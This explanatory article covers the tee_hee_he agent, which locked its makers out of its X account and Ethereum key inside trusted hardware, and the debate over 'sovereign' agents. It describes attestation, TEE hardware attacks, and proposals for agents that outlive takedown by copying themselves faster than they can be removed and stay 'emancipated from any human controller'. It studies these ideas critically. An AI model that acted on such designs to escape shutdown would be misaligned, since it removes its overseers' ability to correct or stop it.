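# Should AI agents hold keys that no human can reach? The tee_hee_he experiment and the debate over "provably sovereign" agents

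## What did the tee_hee_he experiment do?

tee_hee_he is an AI agent that began posting on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 29 October 2024. An AI agent here means a program that sends text to a language model, takes what comes back and acts on it, in this case by publishing short messages. Members of Nous Research, a company that develops language models, built it together with Teleport, a project of Flashbots[X], which belongs to a research organisation working on the Ethereum blockchain. The posts themselves were mostly nonsense. The experiment was in the password. The program generated it inside protected hardware, along with the key to an Ethereum wallet, so that the people who launched the agent could read neither.

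The makers called the agent "fully autonomous", a phrase that covers at least four different properties: the agent holds a key or password that nobody else can use, it acts without a human prompting it, it is free of secret interference, and it is impossible to shut down. An agent can easily have some of these properties without the others. The makers of tee_hee_he locked themselves out of its accounts, but they could still shut it down at any moment by unplugging one computer.

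### An account that might be a puppet

The makers meant tee_hee_he as a contrast to Truth Terminal, an account that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024. Truth Terminal used a language model to post provocative and absurd material, and it soon attracted a lot of money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after negotiating with it in public. $GOAT followed, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency token with little purpose beyond the joke and the trading. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, buyers coaxed the bot into discussing the coin until it posted an endorsement, and the attention helped push up the price. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, puts the coin's peak value at $1 billion.

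Because so much money followed Truth Terminal's posts, it matters who wrote them. Hu and colleagues present Truth Terminal as a chatbot that manages its own X account and wallet. Nous Research described a human copying the model's output and pasting it into X by hand. Nous gave the more specific account and did not accuse anyone of cheating. The operator may have relayed every word faithfully, but followers had no way to check.

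The makers called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player inside its cabinet. Whoever creates an AI account normally holds its password and the key to its wallet. That person can write or delete posts or move the funds, and onlookers would see it as the AI's work. Promising to stay away doesn't help much, because people cannot deliberately forget a password, and nobody else could confirm it if they did. Followers also can't tell whether the developer has changed the program.

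So the creator must never have seen the working password. Exclusive custody means that only the agent's program can use the key or password. The makers wanted exclusive custody and evidence of it that a stranger could check.

### Private keys, sealed hardware and certificates

A private key is the secret number that signs transactions from a cryptocurrency address. When a transaction arrives, the computers on the Ethereum network check that it has a valid digital signature, which only the private key can produce. Ethereum has no bank to check a customer's identity and no help desk to reset a password, so whoever can use the key controls the funds. Someone who copies the key has the same power as the original holder, and the copying leaves no trace.

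An ordinary server is a poor place for such a secret because its owner can read its memory and disk. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The processor seals off a region of memory that even the host machine's operating system cannot read. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use TEEs for biometric checks and for protecting keys, and cloud companies offer them as "confidential computing".

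A TEE is only one way to make a computer that strangers can rely on. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) judge such "trusted computers" by three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay inside), integrity (the program runs as written) and availability (it keeps running). A public blockchain is highly available because many machines run it at once, but most blockchains expose their data to everyone, so they can't keep a password secret. A TEE can, but it sits in a machine that somebody owns and can switch off. The makers needed secrecy, so they used a TEE and accepted that its owner could switch it off.

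Secrecy alone would not persuade an onlooker, who can't see into the machine either. For that the makers relied on remote attestation: a certificate, signed with keys traceable to the chip maker, stating which program is running inside a TEE. Engineers call the certificate a "quote". It depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that anyone can compute from a file. Change one character of the file and the fingerprint comes out completely different. Nous Research listed four fields as the important ones:

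- a hash of the whole machine image, meaning the operating system and other software that the virtual machine starts from, together with its start-up settings;
- data that the program itself supplies, which for tee_hee_he included the name of the X account;
- the state of the hardware, including whether its basic firmware matches an up-to-date version with a good security record;
- a chain of signatures that leads back to Intel's public key.

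The program requested the certificate immediately after changing the account's password. If the published code is the code that ran, a certificate containing that account name could exist only after the makers' old password had stopped working.

How would a stranger check all this? Phala's *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024), which came out the day after the launch, is a walk-through. Phala maintains Dstack, the software that tee_hee_he ran on, so it had an interest in a good result, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic. The key piece is a register that works as a log to which the machine can only add. It starts at zero. For each component that goes into the log, the machine replaces the register's current value R with

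R′ = SHA-384(R followed by the component's hash)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can remove or reorder an entry without changing the final number. Phala fed in three entries (one each for the file system, the application and a security certificate) and arrived at exactly the number in tee_hee_he's quote.

The application's entry was the hash of a configuration file, which the makers couldn't publish because it also contained passwords for outside services. Phala used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving something about data without revealing the data. It showed that the secret file had the right hash and pointed to the program image the makers had published. A reader could then download and inspect that image. Even if every check passes, the result identifies only the program and the machine, and doesn't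 prove that no human has any influence.

### The handover

Sealing the wallet took almost no work. The program generated the wallet's private key inside the TEE, and the makers wrote the code so that it never sent the key to any external service. No human had ever held the key, so the makers didn't have to remove anyone's access.

An X account is harder because a person opens it and knows its first password, and the company offers several ways to recover it. The makers had to close off every way back in. They had some experience from Teleport's existing prototype, which, according to Account-Link, let people lend out their X accounts through a TEE. Each loan took the form of a token that the holder could trade or give away. In *TEE-enabled Social Games*, Sun, MacArthur and colleagues describe using the prototype for a livestreamed magic show in which audience volunteers posted together through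 delegated accounts. tee_hee_he went further than lending, since its human owner was to give up the account entirely.

The program did most of the job itself, by driving a web browser from inside the TEE:

1. The makers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, an email provider. They chose Cock.li because an account there can exist without any recovery address, and because its password page was easy to automate. The program confirmed that no recovery option existed, generated a new password and set it. The makers could no longer read the agent's mail.
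2. The program logged in to X, generated another new password inside the TEE and set that too.
3. It changed the X account's contact address to the Cock.li address, so that a "forgot my password" message would reach the program and nobody else.
4. It deleted any linked phone number, which a human could have used to reset the password. It disconnected all outside apps, because an app that once had permission to post could still use it. It also ended every open session, in case one of the makers was still logged in on a browser somewhere.
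5. It obtained an OAuth token, a credential that X issues to software so that the software can act without the password. This one allowed it to read, post and send direct messages. The makers could have had the program go on clicking through web pages, but the token was tidier and less likely to set off X's detection of unusual activity.

Nous Research also mentioned a much simpler option, in which the agent could sign each message with its Ethereum key and followers could disregard any unsigned message. This would have shown which messages the agent wrote without requiring it to have sole control of the passwords. But a developer with the password could still have deleted the agent's posts or added unsigned ones, and the makers wanted the account itself to belong to the agent.

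### The system in operation

The agent ran on one server with Intel TDX, a kind of TEE that protects an entire virtual machine. Dstack ran on top of that and hosted the agent's program. The virtual machine had no administrator login and no remote access, so the only control the makers had was to stop it. It held the account credentials, the loop of instructions that drove the agent, and a database that served as the agent's memory. A timer prompted the agent. According to Nous, the agent posted every 30 minutes, though a later critic quoted the makers as describing bursts of about 20 minutes every two hours.

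The hardware protected the agent's passwords and instructions, but not the language model that wrote its text. The program sent queries to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models at various providers, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

The makers also set the program to release the account credentials seven days after launch. It would print them to a log that the administrators could read, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The makers described no such release for the Ethereum key.

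The project's descriptions differ somewhat on how final the handover was. In the launch post, Nous Research offered a way to deploy a "truly autonomous agent" with "secure guardrails", and treated the seven-day release as a safety feature. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the introduction to the code repository, lists stricter requirements for true autonomy, including that the transfer of control to the AI must be "technically irreversible". The same document includes the seven-day recovery period a few lines later. These descriptions conflict, at least for the X account. "Guardrails" is the more accurate one, because the design gave the program exclusive custody for only one week.

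### Launch day and the $TEE token

The launch post credits six creators, mostly by their online handles: ropirito, sxysun, socrates1024, karan4d, rpal_ and dillonrolnick. The MEV Letter, a weekly digest on the Flashbots forum, lists the same six. Socrates1024 is the computer scientist Andrew Miller, who also co-wrote the survey by Allen and colleagues.

According to Phala's timeline, which uses Pacific time, the account's first post went up at 3:16 pm on 29 October, and two of the makers announced the project at 4:11 pm. At 4:45 pm, a stranger created a memecoin called $TEE on Ethereum. The makers released all of the code at 7:19 pm. Some reports give the date as 30 October, which it already was in Asia, but any account that puts the launch in December 2024 is wrong.

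The first buyers of $TEE were therefore trading on a claim of provable autonomy about two and a half hours before the full code was out, which doesn't seem to have deterred them. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reported that the token's total value approached $50 million within six hours. By the time of the report, on 31 October, it had fallen to $20 million and many buyers had lost money.

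The makers had said in capital letters in the launch post that the experiment and the agent were not affiliated with any token. ChainCatcher was not wholly convinced, because the agent's first act had been to publish its wallet address, which looked to traders like an invitation, and the makers had illustrated their post with a meme from an earlier AI token. That is thin evidence of a plan. Attestation can show that the program inside the TEE had no code for issuing a token, but not what any of the people involved did from their own wallets, so Phala went too far in arguing that it made it easy to verify that the agent and the token had no link. The makers' denial rests on their word, and nobody seems to have produced evidence against it.

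### After the launch

*Setting Your Pet Brick Free* gives the fullest account of the following days, but its anonymous writer, Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User, was promoting a rival agent with its own token. By this account, the creator of $TEE sent 5% of the supply to tee_hee_he's wallet, and the price crashed when the makers of tee_hee_he denounced $TEE and all similar tokens as scams. X then suspended tee_hee_he's account after somebody reported it, which blocked access for six days. Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions, also put a phishing label on the $TEE contract. The writer suspected that the makers had reported the token to Etherscan, but offered no evidence.

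The suspension is plausible, though this is the only source for it. The post includes an attestation document for the rival agent with a timestamp of 4 November 2024, so the writer was probably at work before tee_hee_he's seven days were up. If so, "six days" may be the time left on the lock when the suspension came. That would fit the writer's complaint that the agent was effectively inactive until the lock expired and that any rescue would have meant human intervention. Exclusive custody kept the makers out of the account but did not protect the program against X.

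The program was due to release the credentials on 5 November. There seems to be no public account of whether it did, whether the makers took the account back, or whether they relaunched the agent under a new lock. A few traces suggest that the project didn't end that week. The makers' code repository was updated on 7 November. Later that month, at the ETHGlobal Bangkok hackathon, a team that included sxysun built a chatbot in the form of a cartoon chief executive. Their write-up, *TEE.CEO*, says that half of it runs on Intel TDX "alongside tee_hee_he". This suggests that the makers still had the agent on a server, but doesn't show that the agent was posting or still had sole use of its password.

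The wallet's later history is also unclear. It apparently received the 5% of $TEE. ChainCatcher, citing an X user, reported that the first address to send anything to the wallet belonged to a very early buyer of the token. That first transfer may have been the 5%. No published report seems to describe the agent spending or sending funds. Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone can trace the wallet's transactions.

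In December 2024 two newer projects, Spore.fun and aiPool, adopted the method. ChainCatcher's *The application of TEE in AI agents* (2024), published on 27 December, reported that their agents ran in TEEs on Phala's network and held their own wallet keys, and said the agents had complete autonomy over their crypto assets. Spore.fun, created by Marvin Tong of Phala, who had also worked on the hackathon chatbot, also let agents breed. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "children" once the total value of its token reached a threshold, at that time $500,000, and agents that did badly died out. The children inherited a file of behavioural settings, according to Suzuki (2026) in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*. Humans still had some influence, since holders of a parent's token voted on what its children would be like.

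## How much human control did it remove?

The certificate supports the fairly narrow claim that a genuine Intel machine with acceptable firmware started a known program inside a TEE, and that this program took over the X account named in the certificate. The part about the account takeover holds only if the published code is the code that ran.

In the launch post, Nous Research went further and wrote that the method let agents prove they were "free from human meddling". But the language model ran on somebody else's computers, so the certificate can't show that its answers reached the agent unaltered. It also can't show that the program was harmless. If the makers had hidden an instruction in the code to post whatever a particular stranger sent, the hardware would still have certified the program, and someone would have had to read the code to find the instruction.

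The certificate also gives no assurance that the machine will stay on. The makers acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it".

### Who could still intervene

The table shows what each party could do to tee_hee_he during its first week. An asterisk marks an inference from the design. The other cells follow the makers' description, except for X's suspension of the account, which comes from a single anonymous report.

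| Party | Read the secrets? | Steer the agent? | End it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the makers) | Account passwords only after seven days; wallet key not at all | Only through the code and instructions they wrote before launch | Yes, by cutting the power |
| Host of the machine | No, short of a physical attack | No, though it could delay or block network traffic* | Yes, by stopping the virtual machine |
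| X | The X password when the program logs in, but not the wallet key* | Could delete posts or filter what the agent reads* | Reportedly suspended the account; the program could keep running* |
| Email provider | The agent's mail, including password-reset messages* | Could reset the X password and post as the agent* | No, though it could close the mailbox* |
| OpenRouter and the model provider | The prompts, but no passwords unless the program included them* | OpenRouter could alter the model's answers; so could the model provider* | Could silence it by refusing its requests* |
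| Chip maker (Intel) | Possibly, with help from someone at the machine* | Could certify a different program as the real one* | No, though it could withdraw the machine's certification* |
| Attacker with physical access | Yes, with methods published since the launch* | Could run an altered program under a forged certificate* | Yes, by cutting the power* |

The email provider had more power than the makers' description suggests. The staff of Cock.li ran the mail server, and any message to reset the X password would have passed through it. Nous Research had considered closing this gap by running an email server inside the TEE, but chose the existing provider instead. The makers were therefore locked out of the X account, but X and Cock.li could still have taken it from the program.

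The Ethereum key is a stronger case, since its secrecy depended on the program and the hardware alone.

The table includes Intel because the company could sign a false certificate, although nothing suggests that it did so here. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that a TEE's manufacturer knows the key that signs the machine's certificates, or the secret behind that key, which is how the manufacturer can vouch for the machine.

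The makers had another way to silence the agent. Their secret configuration file contained passwords for outside services, so they had presumably opened the OpenRouter account themselves and could have closed it. They may also belong in the last row of the table, because if they could unplug the machine, they or somebody working for them could probably also open its case.

### Attacks on the hardware

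In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that need that kind of access, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. A TEE encrypts what it keeps in memory, but today's server TEEs always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. An attacker who recognises the repeats can work out some of the secrets. Intel's older TEE for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai.

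The WireTap attack, disclosed on 30 September 2025, extracted the keys that sign certificates for SGX, an Intel TEE that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 and the duration of the attack at under 45 minutes. The researchers behind WireTap told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data inside.

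Battering RAM, from a team at KU Leuven, used a device that cost less than 50 euros. The device redirects memory addresses, which lets an attacker extract secrets and corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The attack works against both SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. Both attacks applied to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. tee_hee_he ran on TDX, which needs newer machines, so neither attack, as published, would have worked on it.

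The TEE.fail attack would have broken the protections tee_hee_he relied on. It appeared on 28 October 2025, one day short of a year after the agent's launch. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With that key they could sign a certificate for any program running on a computer with no protection. They also tested the method on Dstack, the software that hosted tee_hee_he, and found that it broke TDX's guarantees for every application relying on Dstack.

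Neither chip maker promised a repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason. The companies have a point, since they sell these chips for guarded data centres and had excluded physical attackers from the start. But Chuang and colleagues observe that many blockchain projects use TEEs so that users needn't trust whoever runs the machine. The tee_hee_he proof was supposed to rule out control by the experiment's makers, who were also the people best placed to reach the hardware.

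A forged certificate does more damage to "provable" custody than a stolen wallet key, which would compromise only one agent. Someone who extracts a signing key from any suitable machine can announce a new agent, show a certificate that passes the standard checks, and still keep the agent's password. Followers would have to take the operator's word, as they did with Truth Terminal.

How much doubt does this cast on the original certificate? Some, but I would be wrong to treat 2024 and 2026 alike.

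Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and nobody had published a way to extract these keys from a TDX machine. The makers would have had to discover a method themselves and go to a lot of trouble to fake a joke account. A similar certificate issued today deserves less trust.

The attacks have since become cheaper. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a device whose parts cost $159. An attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest through software. The device drops some writes to memory without the processor detecting it, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, the team used it to make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a legitimate one.

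Some attacks on AMD's chips need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious software on the host can read a protected machine's memory or forge its certificates. Neither attack applies to the Intel hardware that tee_hee_he ran on.

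A proper fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for as of 2026. The workarounds try to establish where a machine is. *Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, the organisation behind one of tee_hee_he's two teams, acknowledges that a certificate looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. One workaround is Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses currently confirm that a provider controls particular machines. Another is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a given machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The Ritual employee's overview described the endorsement's tools as unfinished, but Sakurai reports that Intel now ships the endorsement with its attestation software. Sakurai's own version works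 across several makers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to a check.

These measures would make it harder to pass off a computer in a basement as one in a guarded building, but they would also require everyone to trust a human institution again. If an agent has an ownership endorsement from a cloud company, its key is out of human reach only as long as the company keeps its own staff and visitors away from the memory slots.

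### Keys without a TEE

Nous Research argued that exclusive ownership is "only achievable via TEEs", because an agent needs to store secrets and compute with them privately. The launch post dismissed the main cryptographic alternatives in one sentence. The argument is fairly good for passwords but too strong for cryptocurrency.

One alternative is to split the private key. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, sketches a design in which several computers each run a copy of the agent and hold one share of the key. When the copies agree on a payment, the computers jointly sign it without ever putting the whole key together. An attacker who breaks into one computer gets a useless fragment. If the computers also generate their shares jointly, no deployer ever knows the key.

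Enough of the parties could collude to sign anything. Running several copies also costs more, and language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the copies need a way to settle on one. But a TEE is vulnerable too, to anyone who can open the server. Whether five independent operators are safer than one sealed machine depends on who the operators are. The two methods can also be combined by putting each key share in a separate TEE, though the Ritual employee's overview warns that this slows the system and adds network traffic.

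A smart-contract wallet can work without a private key, so there is no secret to steal. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold funds, releasing them only under conditions written into its code. A participant in the forum discussion proposed a wallet that would pay out on receiving a mathematical proof that the agent's published program had produced the transaction. Producing such proofs for a large language model takes an enormous amount of computation, so the method currently suits simple agents, or a small part of a complicated one. The contract's author also has to leave out any power to change the rules later, or the deployer regains control.

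Neither method helps much with a social media account. X requires a complete password or access token and doesn't accept a mathematical proof instead, so a TEE was the practical choice for the account. The makers would have had other options if they had wanted only a wallet they couldn't access.

### Automation and autonomy

Even a perfectly safe key may not make an agent autonomous. In a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of academic researchers, Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. They trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomy." People who work on AI usually mean intelligence autonomy, which is an agent's ability to choose actions from its own perception and learning instead of fixed rules. People who work on blockchains usually mean execution autonomy, which is a program's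 resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown.

A wallet doesn't make a model any better at deciding what to do, and it doesn't stop an administrator from switching off the server. It does add automation, because the agent can pay for things without a human approving each payment. Allen and colleagues add that ordinary financial systems can offer this too, although a blockchain may be less likely to block a payment because a machine sent it.

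tee_hee_he had whatever intelligence autonomy its language model had, and the same model under a human-held password would have had just as much. Its execution autonomy was patchy. The TEE made the program hard to tamper with, which is more than a wallet alone would have done. But X could censor it and the makers could shut it down. Since Andrew Miller worked on both the agent and the survey, the distinction comes partly from inside the project, though with 25 authors it would be a stretch to read the passage as his verdict on tee_hee_he.

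### Degrees of sovereignty

Execution autonomy comes in degrees, and Hu and Rong (2026) offer a way to compare them in *Sovereign Agents*. They call an agent sovereign to the extent that no single party can override its continued existence. On their account, sovereignty depends on the infrastructure and has little to do with the agent's intelligence. A program following rigid rules could be far more sovereign than a brilliant agent on a rented cloud server.

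Hu and Rong divide the infrastructure into six layers: physical cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the network that matches programs with computers, the TEE, and the agent itself. Each layer has some degree of "hardness", or resistance to intervention and collapse. Spreading a program over many machines makes it harder to stop, as does giving it sole control of its keys, preventing later changes to its code, or funding it from more than one source. Hu and Rong note that an agent stays vulnerable to failure at any layer. One soft layer can therefore be enough to let someone shut the agent down, even if the other layers are hard.

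Hu and Rong don't discuss tee_hee_he, but by their criteria it falls near the soft end. It had sole control of its wallet key, and nobody could edit its program while it ran. But it depended on one server, one social network and one route to a language model. It was harder to interfere with than Truth Terminal but about as easy to stop.

Hu and Rong also discuss Freysa, an agent that controlled a prize pool and that people tried to persuade to pay out. They report that humans could change its decisions only by persuading it, and they conclude that it was sovereign only over the prize money. They don't explain where Freysa's model ran or who could have turned it off, so its place on the rest of the scale is uncertain.

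Hu and Rong put Spore.fun, the project with the breeding agents, close to the hard end because its agents combined sealed keys with their own tokens and smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. They write that even the original developers could not read the agents' keys or terminate the agents.

The evidence for this is thin. Hu and Rong don't present a certificate for any particular agent or report a failed attempt to shut one down. The claim about keys depends on TEEs of the kind that Chuang and colleagues broke, and Phala now acknowledges that attestation doesn't prove where a program runs "or who can touch it". The claim about termination is weaker, because Phala's cloud, according to the Ritual employee's overview, runs on servers from ordinary hosting companies, which could switch them off. Spore.fun's creator also worked at Phala, so the developers were unusually close to the people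 who ran the machines. To show that nobody could end an agent, the project would need to cut one off from its host and have it start up elsewhere with the same keys and enough money to pay the new host.

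## Why build an agent that no human can control?

Locking the deployer out of an agent makes it harder for them to cheat with it but also harder to repair it, so people who do this presumably expect some benefit. To find out what they expect, Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most were developers or founders at blockchain and decentralised-computing companies. The researchers also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, and Andrew Miller, one of the makers of tee_hee_he.

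The main motive was distrust of other people. One developer said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another liked that agents hold their own keys because then the coins "won't be dumped", meaning that no insider can suddenly sell them all. Some disliked the concentration of power in large companies. The creator of a social app wanted a program that would keep carrying out a group's policy without anyone getting up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

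The sample was small, and the researchers found many participants through other participants. Nearly everyone in it had a professional stake in the technology. The study is a good source for the reasons builders give, but not for how many people share them.

### Proof that the agent isn't a puppet

Nous Research argued that people follow an AI account because they think a machine is writing it, and that they can't check this while a human has the password. It concluded that an AI without a certificate of exclusive ownership of its accounts is "just a sophisticated puppet".

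The problem goes well beyond joke accounts. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines agents that supposedly invest money in decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts do the work of banks and exchanges. Zhao belongs to IC3, the research group behind the survey on autonomy, and Yu and Sui to Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. Of 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, 1,035 fitted their definition of a DeFi agent, and they studied ten closely. They chose large projects of different kinds, so the ten aren't a representative sample.

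Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. Four had public wallet addresses, so anyone could look up their transactions, but the researchers still couldn't establish whether a program or a person had started each trade. A blockchain records which key signed, and a person with the key produces the same signature as the program. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals Protocol, one of the two biggest agent platforms, by September 2025, but its team said that most were basic connections to other services, with little advanced trading of their own. The team behind ElizaOS, the other of the two, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

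Yu and colleagues also calculated the gains and losses of 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain. They inferred purchases and sales from daily changes in each wallet's balance, matched each sale to the earliest unsold purchase, and added the gain or loss on any tokens the wallet still held. By the end of February 2026, the holders had collectively lost $191.7 million, while the projects' own treasuries were $34.3 million ahead on paper. About 62% of the wallets had lost money, and the top 1% of profitable wallets had taken 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion. The paper puts the holders' peak collective gain at $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another.

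The headline loss is less informative than it looks. Holders of a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, lost about $166 million (the paper's average loss for the project multiplied by its number of wallets), though the project had only about 1% of all the wallets. The median holder lost less than $30 on every platform. The method also counts a gift, or a transfer between one person's own wallets, as a purchase. Holders of the token linked to Truth Terminal, an account with no proof of autonomy, were $24.1 million ahead as a group.

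The study is good evidence that investors can't tell who is trading, but it doesn't show that hidden humans caused the losses. The tokens fell an average of 93% from their peaks, and sealing the agents' keys would not have prevented that.

The Nous argument is weak where it moves from "nobody can prove it" to "it's a puppet", because an honest operator may have no proof to offer. Without proof, though, followers have no reason to take a claim of autonomy on faith. A reliable record of which posts and trades came from the program could fix this. Yu and colleagues suggest several ways to produce one, including TEEs, zero-knowledge proofs and signed logs. All of these would work on an agent that its deployer can still switch off.

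The makers of tee_hee_he wanted more than a record. They compared the usual AI account to a tightrope walker wearing protection ropes and said they wanted "the AI Philippe Petit", after the man who walked between New York's Twin Towers in 1974. But an audience can see when a protection rope is slack. Petit's walk would have been less thrilling if he had worn one, but still just as much his own work.

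### Protection from the deployer

People who hand money to an agent have more at stake than an audience does. In Oasis' *The Future of Crypto x AI*, the company, which develops TEE technology for agents, argues roughly as follows:

1. Humans control the treasuries of most agents.
2. Whoever controls a treasury can empty it or secretly change how the agent spends it.
3. Strangers can't tell in advance who will do this.
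4. So strangers should not trust an agent with much money until it controls its own funds in a way they can verify.

This is a sales pitch, but its first three steps are sound. If the key is sealed and the program can't change, a user who has read the code knows the same rules will apply tomorrow. The user doesn't need to know who the deployer is, which is useful in a market where many developers are anonymous.

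The conclusion is too strong, however. Protecting depositors requires ruling out theft and secret changes, and a deployer can give up those powers while keeping others. Someone who can pause an agent's payments but not redirect them can't steal. Neither can someone whose code changes become public a week before they take effect, as long as depositors can withdraw in the meantime. The argument is therefore against secret interference, and may be compatible with an override that everybody can see.

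Sealing the treasury also protects people less than some builders think. The coins in the agent's wallet "won't be dumped", as the developer said, but the deployer can buy the same token early through a personal wallet and sell it once the agent becomes popular. Yu and colleagues found that gains were concentrated, which they consider consistent with early insiders doing well, though they did not identify the wallets' owners.

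### Surviving without any one company

Besides the deployer, the model provider can interfere with an agent. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the blockchain company Ritual, argues that an agent which rents its model from a single provider works only as long as the provider allows. The provider can withdraw access, raise the price, tighten its policies or change the model without notice. It may also be able to read the agent's reasoning and refuse service selectively, so the agent can't promise to be neutral. Ritual concludes that lasting agents should use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and should be able to move to a new host with their identity and memory intact. The company now advertises a network of independent hosts that an agent pays from its own wallet, so that "no single company can switch it off".

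Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who study such systems without recommending them, set out what survival would take. The agent must first cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_op

Here E[R] is the revenue it expects over some period, and C_op is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition still stops when somebody shuts down its only server. To get past that, it has to rent new machines and copy itself onto them, along with its keys and memory, fast enough that

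λ_spawn > λ_takedown

which means that new copies start up faster than anyone can remove the old ones.

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues thought the first condition was still hard to meet, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. That result dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can earn. The index also doesn't measure running costs, so even a high score wouldn't guarantee a profit. Qu and colleagues expect the condition to become easier to meet as models get more efficient and computing gets cheaper, and they note that an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow line of work. However, an agent that needs a closed model to make money depends on the kind of provider that Ritual warns about.

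The argument fails if it equates independence from any one company with independence from everybody. A business that rents servers from two cloud providers can survive losing one, and it still has an owner who can close it. Qu and colleagues suggest that developers would profit from self-sovereign agents because account suspensions and policy changes threaten their income. But a developer can spread that risk over several platforms and keep a master key.

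The Ritual Foundation invites developers to build agents that "live forever" and "remain emancipated from any human controller". Yet Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* insists on a way to revoke compromised programs, because "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system". Somebody has to decide which programs count as compromised. Agents on the network also have to pay for their computing in Ritual's own currency. They would depend on Ritual's network and whoever governs it instead of on one cloud company, which may well be an improvement but falls some way short of emancipation.

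### Agents that keep their own earnings

Ritual's *Vision* also makes an economic case. It predicts that software will do more and more paid work, because value tends to flow to whoever can do a task more cheaply and at larger scale. It argues that agents should therefore be able to keep what they earn, reinvest it and continue operating after the human operator "closes the laptop". Ritual thinks the leading AI companies are unlikely to build such agents, since these companies have publicly promised human oversight and kill switches.

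Investors at a16z crypto, part of Marc Andreessen's venture firm, had published a similar idea earlier. In *A few of the things we’re excited about in crypto (2025)*, Boneh, Broner and colleagues listed what they hoped people would build in the coming year. The list came out on 4 December 2024, according to Haig's *A16z Predict AI Agents, DUNAs, and Tokenization Will Drive Crypto Innovation*. Contributor Carra Wu wrote that AIs with their own wallets could take part in markets without human control. She suggested they might help run energy networks, become valuable players in games, or eventually own a blockchain.

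Four of her colleagues, including Boneh, proposed a "decentralized autonomous chatbot". They started from a bot that used a TEE to prove its autonomy. They didn't name it, but it was presumably tee_hee_he, which had launched five weeks earlier. Their version would attract followers with entertaining or informative posts on decentralised social media, earn money from those followers and manage it in cryptocurrency. Only the chatbot's software would have access to the keys, and it would run on a network of machines that anyone could join, coordinated by a consensus protocol. They thought the chatbot could become "the first truly autonomous billion-dollar entity", and acknowledged that regulatory guardrails might be necessary as risks develop.

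The claim that agents are cheap labour supports using them, but it gives little support for letting them keep the money, because an agent with an owner can do the same work at the same price. An unowned agent's savings benefit it only if it has interests of its own.

The profit motive may not lead to agents without owners either. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings of an agent that copies itself. Each copy could keep everything it earns, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could have a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could also hinder the agents by withdrawing the money.

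### Does the agent own its password?

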